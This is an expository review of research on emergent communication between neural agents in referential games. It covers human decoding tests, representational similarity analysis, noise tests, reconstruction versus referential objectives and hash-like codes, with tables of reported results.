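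Zhang (2024), in *A Combinatorial Approach to Neural Emergent Communication*, illustrates the point with a red triangle. If no other picture shows a triangle, the word "triangle" is enough to identify it. If the same number of distractors includes a triangle of another colour and a red shape of another kind, the sender needs both "red" and "triangle". Zhang argues that random sampling seldom creates the harder case because large image collections contain so many kinds of thing. With 10,000 equally common kinds, a set of 128 pictures has only about a 55% chance of containing two of the same kind, and a set of ten has a chance below 1%.

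Distractors also matter in tests of human languages. *Sources of Intelligibility of Distant Languages* describes an experiment in which English speakers heard two Japanese words and chose the better equivalent of an English word. They did better when the two Japanese words sounded as different as possible.

#### When the sender sees the distractor

The accuracies in the table assume that the symbol depends on the target alone. A sender that also sees the distractor can exceed them. One sender design tested by Lazaridou and colleagues used only two symbols, yet pairs using it won 99% of their rounds, above the 75% limit for sorting targets into two groups.

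Lazaridou and colleagues suggest, from looking at examples, that the two symbols stood roughly for living and non-living things. That can't be the whole rule, because the two pictures were often both animals or both tools, and in those rounds the receiver could only have guessed. To win 99% of rounds, the sender must have taken the distractor into account, perhaps by signalling which picture had more of some property. A person who grasped such a rule could also score far above 75% with only two symbols. High accuracy therefore counts against a two-symbol code only if the sender could not see the distractor, and in both the dolphin-and-fence study and the flag study it could.

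### What an average hides

A test can have an average accuracy of 68% whether every item has that accuracy or none does. Suppose 36% of the items are transparent, so everyone gets them right, and the other 64% are opaque, so everyone guesses between two candidates. The average is then 0.36 × 100% + 0.64 × 50% = 68%.

Lazaridou and colleagues' data could distinguish this mixture from a uniform 68%, because ten people judged each of the 298 pairs. If every pair were equally readable and the answers were independent, all ten people would have answered correctly on about 6 pairs. Under the mixture, they would have done so on about 107. The paper gives individual results only for the dolphin and fence pairs, and those results are compatible with either pattern.

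Even a full count of unanimous pairs wouldn't show whether people understand some of the symbols fully or all of them roughly. A coarse code also produces a mixture, since pairs from different groups are transparent and pairs from the same group are opaque. Telling these two explanations apart requires comparing results for the same symbol with different distractors. If people pick the sea for "dolphin" when the alternative is a street, but guess when the alternative is a lake, they are reading the word as something like "water".

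When people guess what unfamiliar signs mean, accuracy normally varies a lot from sign to sign. Schiefner, Roelofsen and Sümer (2026), in *Iconicity and transparency in Dutch Sign Language*, showed videos of 1,412 signs to hearing Dutch adults who knew no sign language, with the signers' mouths blurred to prevent lip-reading. About nine people typed a meaning for each sign. Only three signs, those for "three", "four" and "to cut", consistently received the right answer, while 973 received no right answers at all. The automatic scoring accepted only exact matches, so close synonyms counted as wrong and the 973 is somewhat too high. Even so, a single average would not show how much accuracy differed between signs.

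People can also differ over the same item. *The Anatomy of Iconicity* reports ratings of how much certain words resemble their meanings. Every rater gave *kpa*, a Siwu word for the sound of a dry impact, between 4 and 5 points. Ratings of *zuratto*, a Japanese word that describes things arranged in a line, ran from 1 to 5, and the average of 2.41 represents few of those raters well.

A decoding study should therefore publish more than its overall accuracy. The most useful additions are:

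- **Accuracy for each symbol and each set of candidates**, with the number of answers behind it. These figures show whether a few easy items carry the average.
- **Accuracy by type of distractor**, with separate figures for distractors from the target's own broad category and from other categories. A large gap between the two points to a coarse reading.
- **The wrong answers.** With ten candidates, people who consistently choose a wrong picture from the right group have understood something. Schiefner and colleagues also measured how varied the answers to each sign were, on a scale from 0, when everyone gives the same answer, to 1, when all the answers differ. This separates a symbol that everyone misreads in the same way from one that simply baffles people.
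- **Accuracy for each participant**, because an average of 68% could come from a few excellent readers among many who guess.
- **The trained receiver's choice on the same items, including its mistakes.** Kondylidis and colleagues measured agreement separately from success, by counting how often the sender itself would have chosen the receiver's action. Similarly, a person who makes the same mistakes as the trained receiver gives better evidence of a common rule than one who merely gets the same easy items right.

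### Why low accuracy does not show that concepts differ

A poor score doesn't necessarily mean that a person lacks the agent's concepts. They may sort the world exactly as the agent does and still not know which symbol goes with which group. For example, the participants in *Shaping Shared Languages* could only have guessed at the made-up words for combinations of shape, colour and amount before learning them, but that wouldn't suggest they couldn't tell colours apart.

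The same point holds for the Dutch signs, on a larger scale. They stood for everyday things that primary-school children are likely to know, so the adults who failed to guess them hardly lacked the concepts. Many of the signs also made sense to people who knew the answer. Schiefner and colleagues showed the signs with their translations to a separate group of Dutch non-signers, who rated how much each sign looked like its meaning. The average was 3.94 on a scale from 1 to 7, and signs that were hard to guess sometimes received high ratings. Some of this could be hindsight, since people can find a resemblance almost anywhere once they know what to look for. To check, the researchers swapped the translations of some signs. These signs averaged 3.52 with the right translation and 1.71 with the wrong one, so the raters were not simply agreeing with whatever they saw.

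Other sign-language data show a closer link between guessing and resemblance. *Psycholinguistic norms for more than 300 lexical signs in German Sign Language* reports a correlation of 0.82 between how often non-signers guessed a sign's meaning and how much they thought the sign resembled it. So signs that people can't guess usually look less like what they stand for. But a weak resemblance between a sign and its meaning gives no reason to think that the signer and the guesser have different ideas of a nut or a belt.

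The best evidence for machine-made codes comes from the flag study, in which Carmeli and colleagues gave GPT-4o's hard-to-read messages to several models under two conditions. In one, the model knew about the code and had GPT-4o's own list of terms and rules. In the other, it had no list and treated the message as ordinary language. Pixtral found the right flag 12% of the time without the list, barely above the 10% expected by chance, and 88% of the time with it. Accuracy rose from 27% to 94% for Qwen and from 53% to 98% for GPT-4o itself. All three models could evidently recognise the features that the messages described, and had mainly lacked the vocabulary.

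The human participants scored 31% on such messages, also without a list. That score is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4o divides up flags in a way that people would find foreign. To find out, an experimenter would have to teach people the code first and then test them on new flags. If they still failed after ample practice, a difference in concepts would become a more plausible explanation.

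## Checking whether the symbols depend on low-level image features

Human accuracy doesn't show whether a code refers to dogs or to raw feature values, so researchers also have to examine the agents. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) recreated the games of Lazaridou and colleagues and found that agents trained on photographs won almost as often when they were given random numbers instead. Much of the doubt about whether emergent symbols refer to objects comes from this result.

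### The 2018 replication

Bouchacourt and Baroni kept the original set-up, with photographs of 463 kinds of object and VGG features as input. The sender saw both candidates and had 100 symbols, although vocabularies from 2 to 1,000 symbols gave similar results. The researchers trained agents on two versions of the game:

- **The same-image game**, in which both agents see the same two photographs.
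- **The different-image game**, in which the receiver sees other photographs of the same two kinds of object. If the sender's target is a beaver, the receiver has to pick out a different beaver.

Lazaridou and colleagues introduced the different-image game to discourage codes based on low-level image features. The two players see different photographs, so knowing the exact shade of one is of little use to the player looking at the other.

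Bouchacourt and Baroni trained 100 pairs of agents on each version, with each pair starting from different random weights. They counted a run as successful if the agents won at least 80% of their validation rounds. By that standard, 96 runs succeeded in the same-image game but only 19 in the different-image game.

### Comparing similarities

Each agent turns VGG's numbers for a photograph into a list of its own, and the trained weights determine how. Bouchacourt and Baroni wanted to know whether these internal lists still reflected the objects in the photographs. Comparing the lists directly is impossible, because they differ in length and the tenth number in one has nothing to do with the tenth number in another. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, avoids the problem by comparing similarities instead:

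1. Take a collection of pictures and record the list of numbers for each one in both systems, for example VGG and the sender.
2. Within each system, calculate how similar every pair of pictures is. Bouchacourt and Baroni used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.
3. Rank the pairs in each system from least to most similar.
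4. Calculate the correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same, around 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose the collection contains two dogs and a car. In VGG, the two dogs have a similarity of 0.8, the first dog and the car 0.1, and the second dog and the car 0.2. If the sender's values for the same pairs are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the pairs rank in the same order and the RSA score is 1. If they are −0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, the order is reversed and the score is −1.

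In the same-image game, agents that learned to communicate ended up less similar to their VGG input than agents that failed. In the successful runs, sender and receiver had an average RSA score of 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the input. In the four failed runs, they scored 0.39 with each other, while the sender scored 0.58 with the input and the receiver 0.42. Bouchacourt and Baroni had expected both agents to stay close to the input, because VGG's features already place similar objects near each other and the agents could have won by preserving that arrangement.

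For some pairs of pictures, the similarity in the input was very different from the similarity for the sender and receiver. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 for the sender and −0.59 for the receiver. A cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the input, but 0.94 for the sender and 0.95 for the receiver.

Bouchacourt and Baroni found that photographs of the same kind of object were less alike, relative to a typical pair, for the sender than in the input. Two such photographs were on average 1.94 standard deviations more similar than a typical pair in the input, but only 0.57 for the sender. For broad classes such as mammals or furniture, the figure fell from 0.61 to 0.30. A harmless kind of drift would have had the opposite effect. The same-image game never requires agents to tell one dog from another, so they could have stopped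 registering differences between dogs, which would have made photographs of the same kind more alike.

These values are still above zero, so the sender's lists retained some information about objects, and Bouchacourt and Baroni's statement that the representations do not capture conceptual properties "at all" is too strong. The different-image game preserved more of this information. Its successful agents scored 0.90 with each other, and the sender scored 0.40 and the receiver 0.37 with the input. Similarity within a kind fell only to 1.07, and similarity within broad classes rose from 0.61 to 0.75.

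### The noise test

As a more extreme check, Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the photographs with random noise and let the trained agents play without further training. If the agents had been communicating about objects, their scores should have dropped to chance, 50%. The scores below are for the best run of each game, which the researchers selected using separate validation data.

| Training | Test: same images | Test: different images | Test: noise |
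|---|---|---|---|
| Same-image game | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different-image game | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The agents trained on the different-image game did better on noise than on that game. Each row describes only one pair of agents, so the table shows that such codes can arise, but not how often.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then tested 1,000 pairs of noise inputs twice, switching which input in each pair was the target. The sender's most likely symbol changed in more than 99% of the pairs. They concluded that the sender was comparing the two inputs rather than giving each one a fixed label.

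That conclusion is less obvious than it looks, because a symbol that depended only on the target would usually change after the swap too. It would stay the same only if the sender used the same symbol for both inputs. With 100 equally common symbols, this happens in 1% of random pairs, so such a sender could change its symbol in at most 99% of swaps. If it used only 38 symbols, as a similar sender did in the original study by Lazaridou and colleagues, the limit would be about 97%. The observed figure is slightly above both limits, which favours the view that the sender compares the two inputs. However, that figure comes from tests on noise images, and the paper reports no such swap for photographs.

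### What success on noise leaves open

In their survey, Lazaridou and Baroni interpret the noise result as evidence that the symbols are ad hoc signals that probably compare shallow visual properties of the images, rather than words for general concepts. The test partly supports this, because it shows that the code can work when the images contain no objects. But it doesn't show that the symbols carry no information about objects when the images do contain them.

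As "noise", Bouchacourt and Baroni gave the agents lists of random numbers in place of VGG's output, rather than showing VGG speckled pictures. The test therefore concerns raw network activations and provides no direct evidence that the agents relied on brightness or any other property of pixels.

Suppose one number in VGG's list tends to be high for furry animals. The sender emits symbol 7 when that number is higher for the target than for the distractor, and symbol 3 when it is lower. With photographs, symbol 7 would mostly go with furry animals, so a person who read it as "furry animal" would often be right, and the code would pass for meaningful in a human test. Yet the same rule would also work for random lists, because one of the two values is always higher.

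In the test with different images, the two agents see different photographs that share only the kinds of object shown. A code that relied entirely on accidental details of individual photographs would score 50%, but the agents scored 72% and 83%. This suggests that their codes contained some information common to photographs of the same kind of object. That information could still have been something simple, such as a colour that most pictures of bananas share.

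The symbols in the original experiments also carried category information. Lazaridou and colleagues grouped objects by the symbol their agents used for them. For agents that had no naming lessons, these groups had a purity of 41% in the same-image game, where random assignment would give 18%, and 45% in the different-image game, where it would give 24%. Bouchacourt and Baroni do not report purity for their own agents, but they trained those agents in the same way.

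Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni found both properties in a single pair of agents in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (2021). Their agents learned to see from scratch, and the receiver chose among 128 photographs, so the chance level was 0.8%. This time the noise consisted of real pictures with random pixels. Agents with separate vision networks won 91% of rounds with photographs and 43% with noise, yet their symbols matched ImageNet's object labels more closely than chance would explain. With a shared vision network, the agents won 85% of the noise rounds, and the researchers found no significant link between symbols and labels. (Agents trained on altered copies of the photographs scored at chance on noise.)

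The link in the agents with separate networks may be slight. Its strength was 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, but with about 2,000 equally common symbols and only 50,000 test pictures, even a random code would score roughly 0.5. The better evidence for a link is that the score differed significantly from those of shuffled labels.

A low RSA score does not prove that category information is missing, either. In *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026) had two agents agree on short messages for photographs without any shared reward. Each agent accepted or rejected its partner's proposals according to how well they fitted its own view of the picture. When the agents had identical vision networks, the RSA score between their messages was 0.94, but the score between messages and visual input was 0.16. Even so,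 one agent could use the other's messages to find the right picture among ten 76% of the time, and messages that both agents used for the same pictures corresponded to recognisable visual categories.

Ochiai and colleagues applied RSA to the messages, while Bouchacourt and Baroni applied it to the agents' internal lists, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Both analyses also share a weakness, because RSA measures whether a system preserves the whole order of similarities, including whether a poodle is closer to a wolf than to a cat. A code can put every dog in one group and every car in another while discarding most of that order.

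### A replication with newer vision networks

Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024) repeated both checks in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*. Their agents played with pairs of photographs from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and the sender saw only the target. Across 15 random starts, the sender's and receiver's representations again became more similar to each other and less similar to the input. The agents also did better than chance on noise. The sender never saw the distractor, so success on noise doesn't require the sender to compare the two inputs.

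The drift also appeared with features from three vision networks besides VGG (DinoV2, CLIP and ResNet). With DinoV2, it appeared in all 42 tested combinations of vocabulary size and message length. Larger vocabularies reduced it somewhat.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues then tried to prevent the drift by adding a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = (1 − RSA between sender and receiver) + (1 − RSA between sender and input) + (1 − RSA between receiver and input)

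The penalty is zero only if the similarity rankings for the two agents and the input are all identical. The terms that compare the agents with the input are essential, because without them the agents could match each other while both moving away from the input. With the penalty, both agents stayed close to the input and communicated as well as they did without it.

With the penalty, the agents also still beat chance on noise. This is perhaps the study's most useful result, because if drift were the reason that agents can communicate about noise, preventing it should have brought them down to chance. Success on noise is therefore poor evidence of drift, and agents that stay close to the input may still develop a code that doesn't need objects. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tentatively suggest that the penalty made the agents' internal lists more alike for noise as well, which could have helped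 them. The RSA score between the agents on noise was 0.54 with the penalty and 0.43 without it.

The researchers also tested the agents on Winoground, a set of picture pairs whose captions use the same words in different arrangements, such as a tree smashed into a car and a car smashed into a tree. Without the penalty, the agents did about as well on these pairs as on noise, and the penalty brought no improvement. The test is demanding for agents trained on fewer than 1,000 photographs, and they may have failed it even if they could tell a tree from a car. Their failure suggests that preserving the input's similarities is not enough to produce a code that describes how objects relate to each other.

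### When agents fail on noise

In other experiments, reported in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues, 2023), agents built on seven widely used vision networks all scored at chance when given pictures of random noise. The researchers take this as a sign that the agents were not communicating only about low-level features. These agents exchanged lists of continuous values rather than symbols, but the same reasoning would apply to a symbolic code.

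However, the agents may have failed on noise because of their vision networks rather than their code. The networks had learned to process photographs and may produce almost the same output for every noise picture. The sender would then be unable to tell the pictures apart, whatever code it used. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents did not have this problem, because their random numbers bypassed VGG.

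Mahaut and colleagues also analysed the messages with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks lists of numbers down into recurring components. Many components seemed to have a clear meaning. In ImageNet, one appeared with pictures of black dogs of several breeds on white backgrounds, including a drawing. But in a collection of scenes, the same component appeared mostly with dark things against white backgrounds, such as people in black clothes, and never with dogs. The researchers suggest that a component may combine simpler properties, such as the colours of the foreground and the background. A person who had seen only the ImageNet pictures would probably have called this component "black dog" and decoded it correctly as long as the test pictures also came from ImageNet.

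The messages can't depend only on colour, because turning all the pictures grey reduced the agents' accuracy much less than blurring them did. This is roughly what one would expect of people. But the component for black dogs shows why a code that fails on noise may still not refer to objects. Dessì and colleagues make the same point about their own agents, which is why they then compared symbols with object labels.

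### Other checks from 2026

Noise tests show whether a code can work without objects, but not what the messages contain when objects are present. In *EmCom-Diffusion*, Omoto and Taniguchi (2026) examine the messages' content by trying to redraw each picture from its message. They trained agents on a referential game, adapted an image generator to the agents' messages, and measured how similar the generated pictures were to the originals. The average similarity, measured with one vision network, was 0.247 for the agents' messages, 0.022 for random messages and 0.438 for human captions.

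So the messages contained a good deal of visual information, though less than the captions gave a generator already trained on English. Some of it may be information that captions leave out. Omoto and Taniguchi also tested whether the messages could identify the more similar of two pictures when the captions gave almost no hint. The redrawn pictures identified it 63% of the time and English translations of the messages 55%, where chance was 50%. To rule out a low-level code, we would need to know whether the messages preserve the identity of objects, their layout or their texture, and the method can't yet show this.

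Another approach is to choose pictures in which a suspected low-level feature doesn't help. Mihai, Weber and Franzon (2026), in *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents*, trained agents to communicate the number of dots in a picture, from one to five. The dots always covered between 5% and 10% of the picture, so the amount of black was not a reliable guide to their number. Even when the receiver saw a different arrangement of dots from the sender, it chose correctly among five candidates about 95% of the time. Mihai and colleagues conclude that the agents communicate number independently of visual features.

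The control they describe removes only one such feature, the total area of the dots. If five dots cover the same area as one dot, each must be smaller, and their combined outline is longer. A sender could therefore have relied on dot size without any notion of number. When the researchers showed it more than five dots, it usually reused its message for five, which is consistent with relying on either dot size or number.

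### Different agents from those in the human test

The two best-known results in this field concern different agents, so combining them doesn't show that people correctly decoded symbols unrelated to objects. In the study with 68% human accuracy, the sender was also trained to name objects. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents learned from the game alone, and their symbols had no English names to show to participants.

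The naming lessons could well have made a difference, because a sender that has to name dolphins can't discard what distinguishes dolphins from fences. *Mutual Influence between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (Ohmer, Marino and colleagues, 2021) provides some support for this. Its agents played with synthetic pictures of objects that differed in colour, size and shape, and kept practising object recognition during the game. Their representations became more alike, as in the other studies, but also more accurately captured the attributes that mattered in the game. However, the game itself required those attributes, so the recognition practice may not fully explain the improvement.

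The naming lessons do not rule out a low-level code either. They worked only in part, and most of the pictures in the human test showed things the sender had no name for. The rule that led the sender from a stretch of sea to "dolphin" could have relied on raw activations that the lessons did not change. Lazaridou and colleagues did not run a noise test on that sender, which would have been a start, and Bouchacourt and Baroni did not train a sender with naming lessons.

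## Checking whether the training game rewarded shortcuts

Noise tests and similarity scores describe codes that agents have already learned. How the agents learned them also matters, because training favours whatever code earns the reward, and a referential game rewards agents only for choosing the right candidate.

Suppose someone sorts photographs into 100 equal piles at random, and both agents memorise the piles. The sender names the target's pile, and the receiver picks the candidate from that pile. With two random candidates, the agents win 99.5% of their games, the same rate as with equal piles sorted by kind of object.

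Adding candidates makes the game harder but gives the meaningful piles no advantage. With 128 candidates, 100 piles of either kind allow about 57% accuracy, and 2,048 piles allow 97%.

Real agents also have to win with photographs they have never seen, so memorising piles isn't enough. They need a rule for working out the symbol from the picture. That rule can still have nothing to do with the objects shown, just as a computer can calculate a checksum from a photograph file without recognising anything in it.

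### Rebuilding a picture and picking one out

Ben Zion and colleagues compared the referential game with a reconstruction game, in which the receiver sees no candidates and has to produce a copy of the target from the message alone. The penalty is the squared distance between the copy and the target, so a closer copy gets a smaller penalty. The penalty in the referential game doesn't depend on how close a wrong candidate is to the target.

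The researchers then defined a minimum condition for a meaningful code, which they call semantic consistency. Two pictures with the same message must on average be more alike than two random pictures. Since a picture is a list of numbers to the agents, the condition can take this form:

average variance among pictures with the same message < variance among all pictures

The average gives more weight to messages that the sender uses more often.

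For example, imagine four pictures of a dot that is 1, 2, 9 or 10 mm wide, and a sender with two symbols. It could use one symbol for the small dots and the other for the large ones, or it could mix them:

| Dots that share a symbol | Variance within a symbol | Variance among all four | Accuracy with two random candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2; 9 and 10 | 0.25 | 16.25 | 75% |
| 1 and 10; 2 and 9 | 16.25 | 16.25 | 75% |

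Only the code in the top row is semantically consistent. Both codes do equally well in the referential game, but the consistent one does much better in the reconstruction game, where the receiver's best answer to a symbol is the average of the pictures that share it. With the consistent code, the receiver draws a dot of 1.5 or 9.5 mm, which is never more than half a millimetre off. With the mixed code, the receiver draws a dot of 5.5 mm whichever symbol it gets, so the symbol doesn't help.

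Ben Zion and colleagues generalise this example in a proof for reconstruction. When the receiver answers with the average of the pictures that share a message, its expected error equals the variance among those pictures. An optimal sender makes that variance as small as possible, so every optimal code is semantically consistent. The theorem assumes that the receiver can learn any mapping from messages to pictures, and that the sender can produce at least one consistent code. It also covers only optimal codes, and training may not reach one.

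For the referential game, the researchers proved that some optimal codes can lack semantic consistency even when a consistent code is available. The game's reward doesn't distinguish meaningful codes from arbitrary ones with the same group sizes, though it doesn't push agents away from meaningful codes either. Other influences may still favour meaningful codes. In many implementations, the receiver compares a representation of the message with a representation of each candidate picture. Ben Zion and colleagues suggest that limits on how the receiver represents pictures might restore consistency, but they leave this to future work.

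They also define a stricter property, spatial meaningfulness, which requires similar messages to go with similar pictures. Participants who read Tucker and colleagues' maps relied on something like this property when they judged an unlabelled dot by its neighbours. With some limits on the receiver, the theory again favours reconstruction, but when the researchers tried to measure the property in trained agents, the results were inconclusive.

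### Whether distance measures meaning

The definition of semantic consistency assumes that pictures close together in the input are also close in meaning. Ben Zion and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation and note that it is doubtful for raw pixels.

If distance means difference in pixel values, a code that sorts photographs into bright and dark is semantically consistent, because bright photographs have more similar pixel values than random ones do. Semantic consistency therefore doesn't rule out the brightness shortcut. A code that names dogs might barely qualify, since a black dog on snow and a white dog on a dark sofa differ in almost every pixel. A sender that uses a different message for every picture qualifies automatically. Ben Zion and colleagues call the property a prerequisite for meaningful communication, but it doesn't guarantee that communication is meaningful.

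The researchers trained agents on two collections of pictures. Shapes has computer-drawn single objects that vary in shape, colour, position and size, and MNIST has handwritten digits. Each message had four symbols from a vocabulary of ten. All agents then had to find the target among 41 candidates, so a random guess would be right 2.4% of the time. Agents trained on reconstruction chose the candidate closest to the picture the receiver had produced. As a baseline, the researchers shuffled the pictures among the messages while keeping the number of pictures per message the same.

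| Pictures | Training game | Accuracy | Variance within a message, compared with shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Reconstruction | 32% | 48% lower |
| Shapes | Referential | 62% | 18% lower |
| MNIST | Reconstruction | 88% | 64% lower |
| MNIST | Referential | 79% | 31% lower |
| MNIST | Referential, distractors always a different digit | 87% | 24% lower |

On Shapes, agents trained on the referential game found the target about twice as often, but their code was much less consistent. It was still more consistent than the shuffled groups, so training did not produce an arbitrary sorting, even though the theory allows one.

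Part of that consistency may come from the set-up. All the agents used vision networks that were first trained to reconstruct pictures and then kept fixed. The researchers also measured distance using such a network's representations rather than pixels. Both choices could favour reconstruction, and agents whose vision networks were trained only through the referential game might have developed a less consistent code.

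The last row of the table tests the distance assumption well. When the distractors always showed a different digit, variance fell the least, but the match between messages and digits improved the most over the shuffled groups. A human reader would want one symbol to cover two people's handwritten sevens even when they look quite different, so the less consistent code was more useful here.

Agents trained on reconstruction also produced messages that matched the digits almost perfectly. However, they used about 2,500 different messages for about 5,400 pictures, so each message covered only about two pictures on average, and groups that small are fairly pure even by chance.

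### Training with altered copies

Another remedy is to keep the referential game but never show the two agents identical pictures. Lazaridou and colleagues had tried this with different photographs of the same kind of object, which requires someone to label the photographs first. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni needed no labels in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* because they gave each agent its own altered copy of the same photograph.

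A program altered the sender's and receiver's copies of the picture independently, cropping and enlarging a random part, changing the colours and sometimes blurring it. A sender that described the exact shade in the top left corner would give the receiver little help, because that corner might be missing or have another colour in the receiver's copy.

The agents trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. Their vision networks started from random weights, so human labels played no part in the training. The sender saw only the target and chose one of 2,048 symbols, and the receiver picked from 128 candidates. The researchers varied whether training used altered copies and whether the two agents shared a vision network. They then tested the agents on four kinds of picture, including photographs of 80 kinds of object that were not in the training set:

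| Altered copies in training | Vision networks | Ordinary photographs | New kinds of object | Random noise | Altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Separate | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% | 1.9% |
| No | Shared | 92.8% | 92.7% | 84.7% | 0.9% |
| Yes | Separate | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% | 65.6% |
| Yes | Shared | 82.2% | 73.7% | 0.8% | 64.4% |

The chance level is 0.8%. Agents trained without altered copies did better on ordinary photographs and on new kinds of object, so anyone judging by those two scores alone would have chosen the wrong agents.

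The column for altered photographs is perhaps stronger evidence than the noise scores, because it uses pictures of real objects. People can usually still recognise an object after its photograph is cropped and recoloured, but these changes cut the scores of agents trained without them from over 90% to almost chance. Those agents' success therefore depended on details of the exact image.

The vision networks gave similar evidence. The researchers trained a simple classifier to name the object in a photograph from the features the sender's network had learned. The classifier was right about 60% of the time with networks trained on altered copies, and less than 5% of the time with the others.

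Dessì and colleagues also tested the sender design from 2016 that compares all the candidates, using a pretrained vision network and 127 distractors. Even when trained without altered copies, it scored at chance on noise, although it won only 31% of rounds with photographs. They leave the reason open.

The number of distractors in training mainly affected accuracy. Agents that trained with altered copies but only one distractor found the target among 128 candidates 7.3% of the time, and they also scored about chance on noise.

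### How closely the symbols match categories

Dessì and colleagues then compared the symbols with ImageNet's labels, using two measures. One is normalized mutual information, which is the number of bits by which knowing the symbol reduces uncertainty about the label, divided by the average of the symbols' entropy and the labels' entropy. It ranges from 0, when the symbol gives no information about the label, to 1, when each determines the other.

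The other measure uses WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy, where a dog is a kind of canine and a canine is a kind of mammal. For each pair of pictures with the same symbol, it counts the steps between their labels in the hierarchy. The pair's similarity is 1 divided by one more than the number of steps, so labels four steps apart score 0.2. The WordNet score is the average over all pairs. Using one symbol for cats and dogs lowers the score less than using one for cats and skyscrapers.

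| Code | Normalized mutual information | WordNet score |
|---|---|---|
| Altered copies, separate networks | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Altered copies, shared network | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| No altered copies, separate networks | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| No altered copies, shared network | Not significant | Not significant |
| Clusters from another vision network | 0.59 | 0.18 |

The clusters in the last row come from a network trained with SimCLR, a method for learning visual features without labels. A program grouped similar features specifically to find coherent sets. Although the agents had trained only to win a game, they matched the labels almost as closely as these clusters did.

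Even a random code would score about 0.5 on normalized mutual information here, because each symbol covers only about 24 test pictures. Those pictures can show at most about 24 of the 1,000 kinds of object, so any symbol appears to narrow down the label considerably.

The same problem affects comparisons between vocabularies of different sizes. With altered copies and separate networks, the score rose from 0.48 with 512 symbols to 0.58 with 2,048. But a random code's score would also have risen, from about 0.36 to 0.51, so the larger vocabulary did not bring a closer match.

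The agents with separate networks and no altered copies developed a code that was significantly linked to categories, yet they also reached 43.4% accuracy on noise. A single code can therefore contain some information about objects and still work when there are no objects to describe. A person might pick up that information and score above chance, while the trained receiver relied mostly on something else.

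When the game used altered copies, some of the most common symbols stood for groups that a person could describe, such as birds on branches, dogs indoors or things that glow in the dark. Dessì and colleagues left open whether people could read the code well enough to work with such agents. Later tests do not settle this question. Tucker and colleagues showed people symbols from agents that had a different design and only ten classes, while Carmeli and colleagues used GPT-4o, which had no training in the game.

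### Codes that work like hashes

*Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games* (Mihai and Hare, 2019) compares low-level codes to hashing. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from data, designed so that different data rarely give the same code. It can reliably identify a picture without indicating what the picture shows.

The researchers measured how much the agents relied on hashing by looking at the candidates the receiver did not choose. In their game, the sender described a small CIFAR-10 photograph with up to five symbols from a vocabulary of 100, and the receiver ranked 128 candidates by how well they fitted the message. Other cars should also rank high if the message means "car", but should be scattered at random if it is a hash.

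About 14 of the 128 candidates belong to the target's class, counting the target itself. Their average rank would be about 60 with a perfect hash, and 7.35 with a message that fully captured the class. Mihai and Hare also counted how many of the top five candidates belonged to the class. They say hashing would score about 1, but 1.4 is more accurate, because random ordering puts an average of 0.4 pictures from the class in the other four places.

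A longer paper, Mihai and Hare (2021), in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, reports averages over seven runs:

| Vision network | What the agents saw | Target ranked first | Target's class in top five | Average rank of target's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet labels | Same picture | 90% | 1.86 | 46 |
| Learned during the game | Same picture | 94% | 1.50 | 57 |
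| Pretrained on ImageNet labels | Separately altered copies | 48% | 2.14 | 38 |
| Learned during the game | Separately altered copies | 72% | 2.00 | 42 |

Agents that learned to see during the game came very close to pure hashing when both saw the same picture. The pretrained network supplied more information about objects, so some of the meaning in codes built on it comes from the people who labelled ImageNet. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018) had already reported that agents struggled to produce structured messages from raw pixels.

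Altered copies moved the learned code's average rank from 57 to 42, about a third of the way from pure hashing to pure object content. Adding random noise to the sender's picture had almost no effect, presumably because the agents could develop a hash that tolerates noise.

Mihai and Hare also gave the sender a second task, working out how far its picture had been rotated, because they reasoned that this would require it to recognise the object. Combining this task with altered copies produced the best average rank for the class, 37, but the receiver ranked the target first only 53% of the time. The 2019 paper had tested just one trained model in each condition, but the later averages largely agree with its results.

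The loss of accuracy isn't surprising, because the candidates usually include a dozen others of the same class as the target. If a message gave only the class, the receiving agent would pick the exact target about 7% of the time. To do better, the agents have to communicate something more, which could be a description that people would also use, such as "a yellow car from the front", or a hash. The ranking measure can't distinguish between these possibilities, and Mihai and Hare call it crude.

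### Games about sets of objects

Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, changed what the message has to accomplish. They compared three games:

- In the reference game, the message picks out a single object, such as one particular red triangle.
- In the set game, it picks out several pictures that fit a concept, such as ten different red triangles. Both agents see the same pictures.
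- In the concept game, the sender and receiver see different examples. A sender that has seen one set of red triangles must help the receiver find the red triangles in another.

The receiver judged each picture separately as a target or a distractor, so chance accuracy was 50% in every game. One collection contained coloured shapes and the other photographs of birds.

Mu and Goodman used adjusted mutual information to measure how well messages matched concepts. This score subtracts the match expected by chance, given how many different messages and concepts there are, so it avoids the problem with the normalized score described above. A random code scores about 0 and a perfect match scores 1.

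| Training game | Shapes: accuracy | Shapes: match | Birds: accuracy | Birds: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 97% | 0.04 | 93% | 0.05 |
| Set | 92% | 0.59 | 89% | 0.17 |
| Concept | 88% | 0.66 | 88% | 0.26 |

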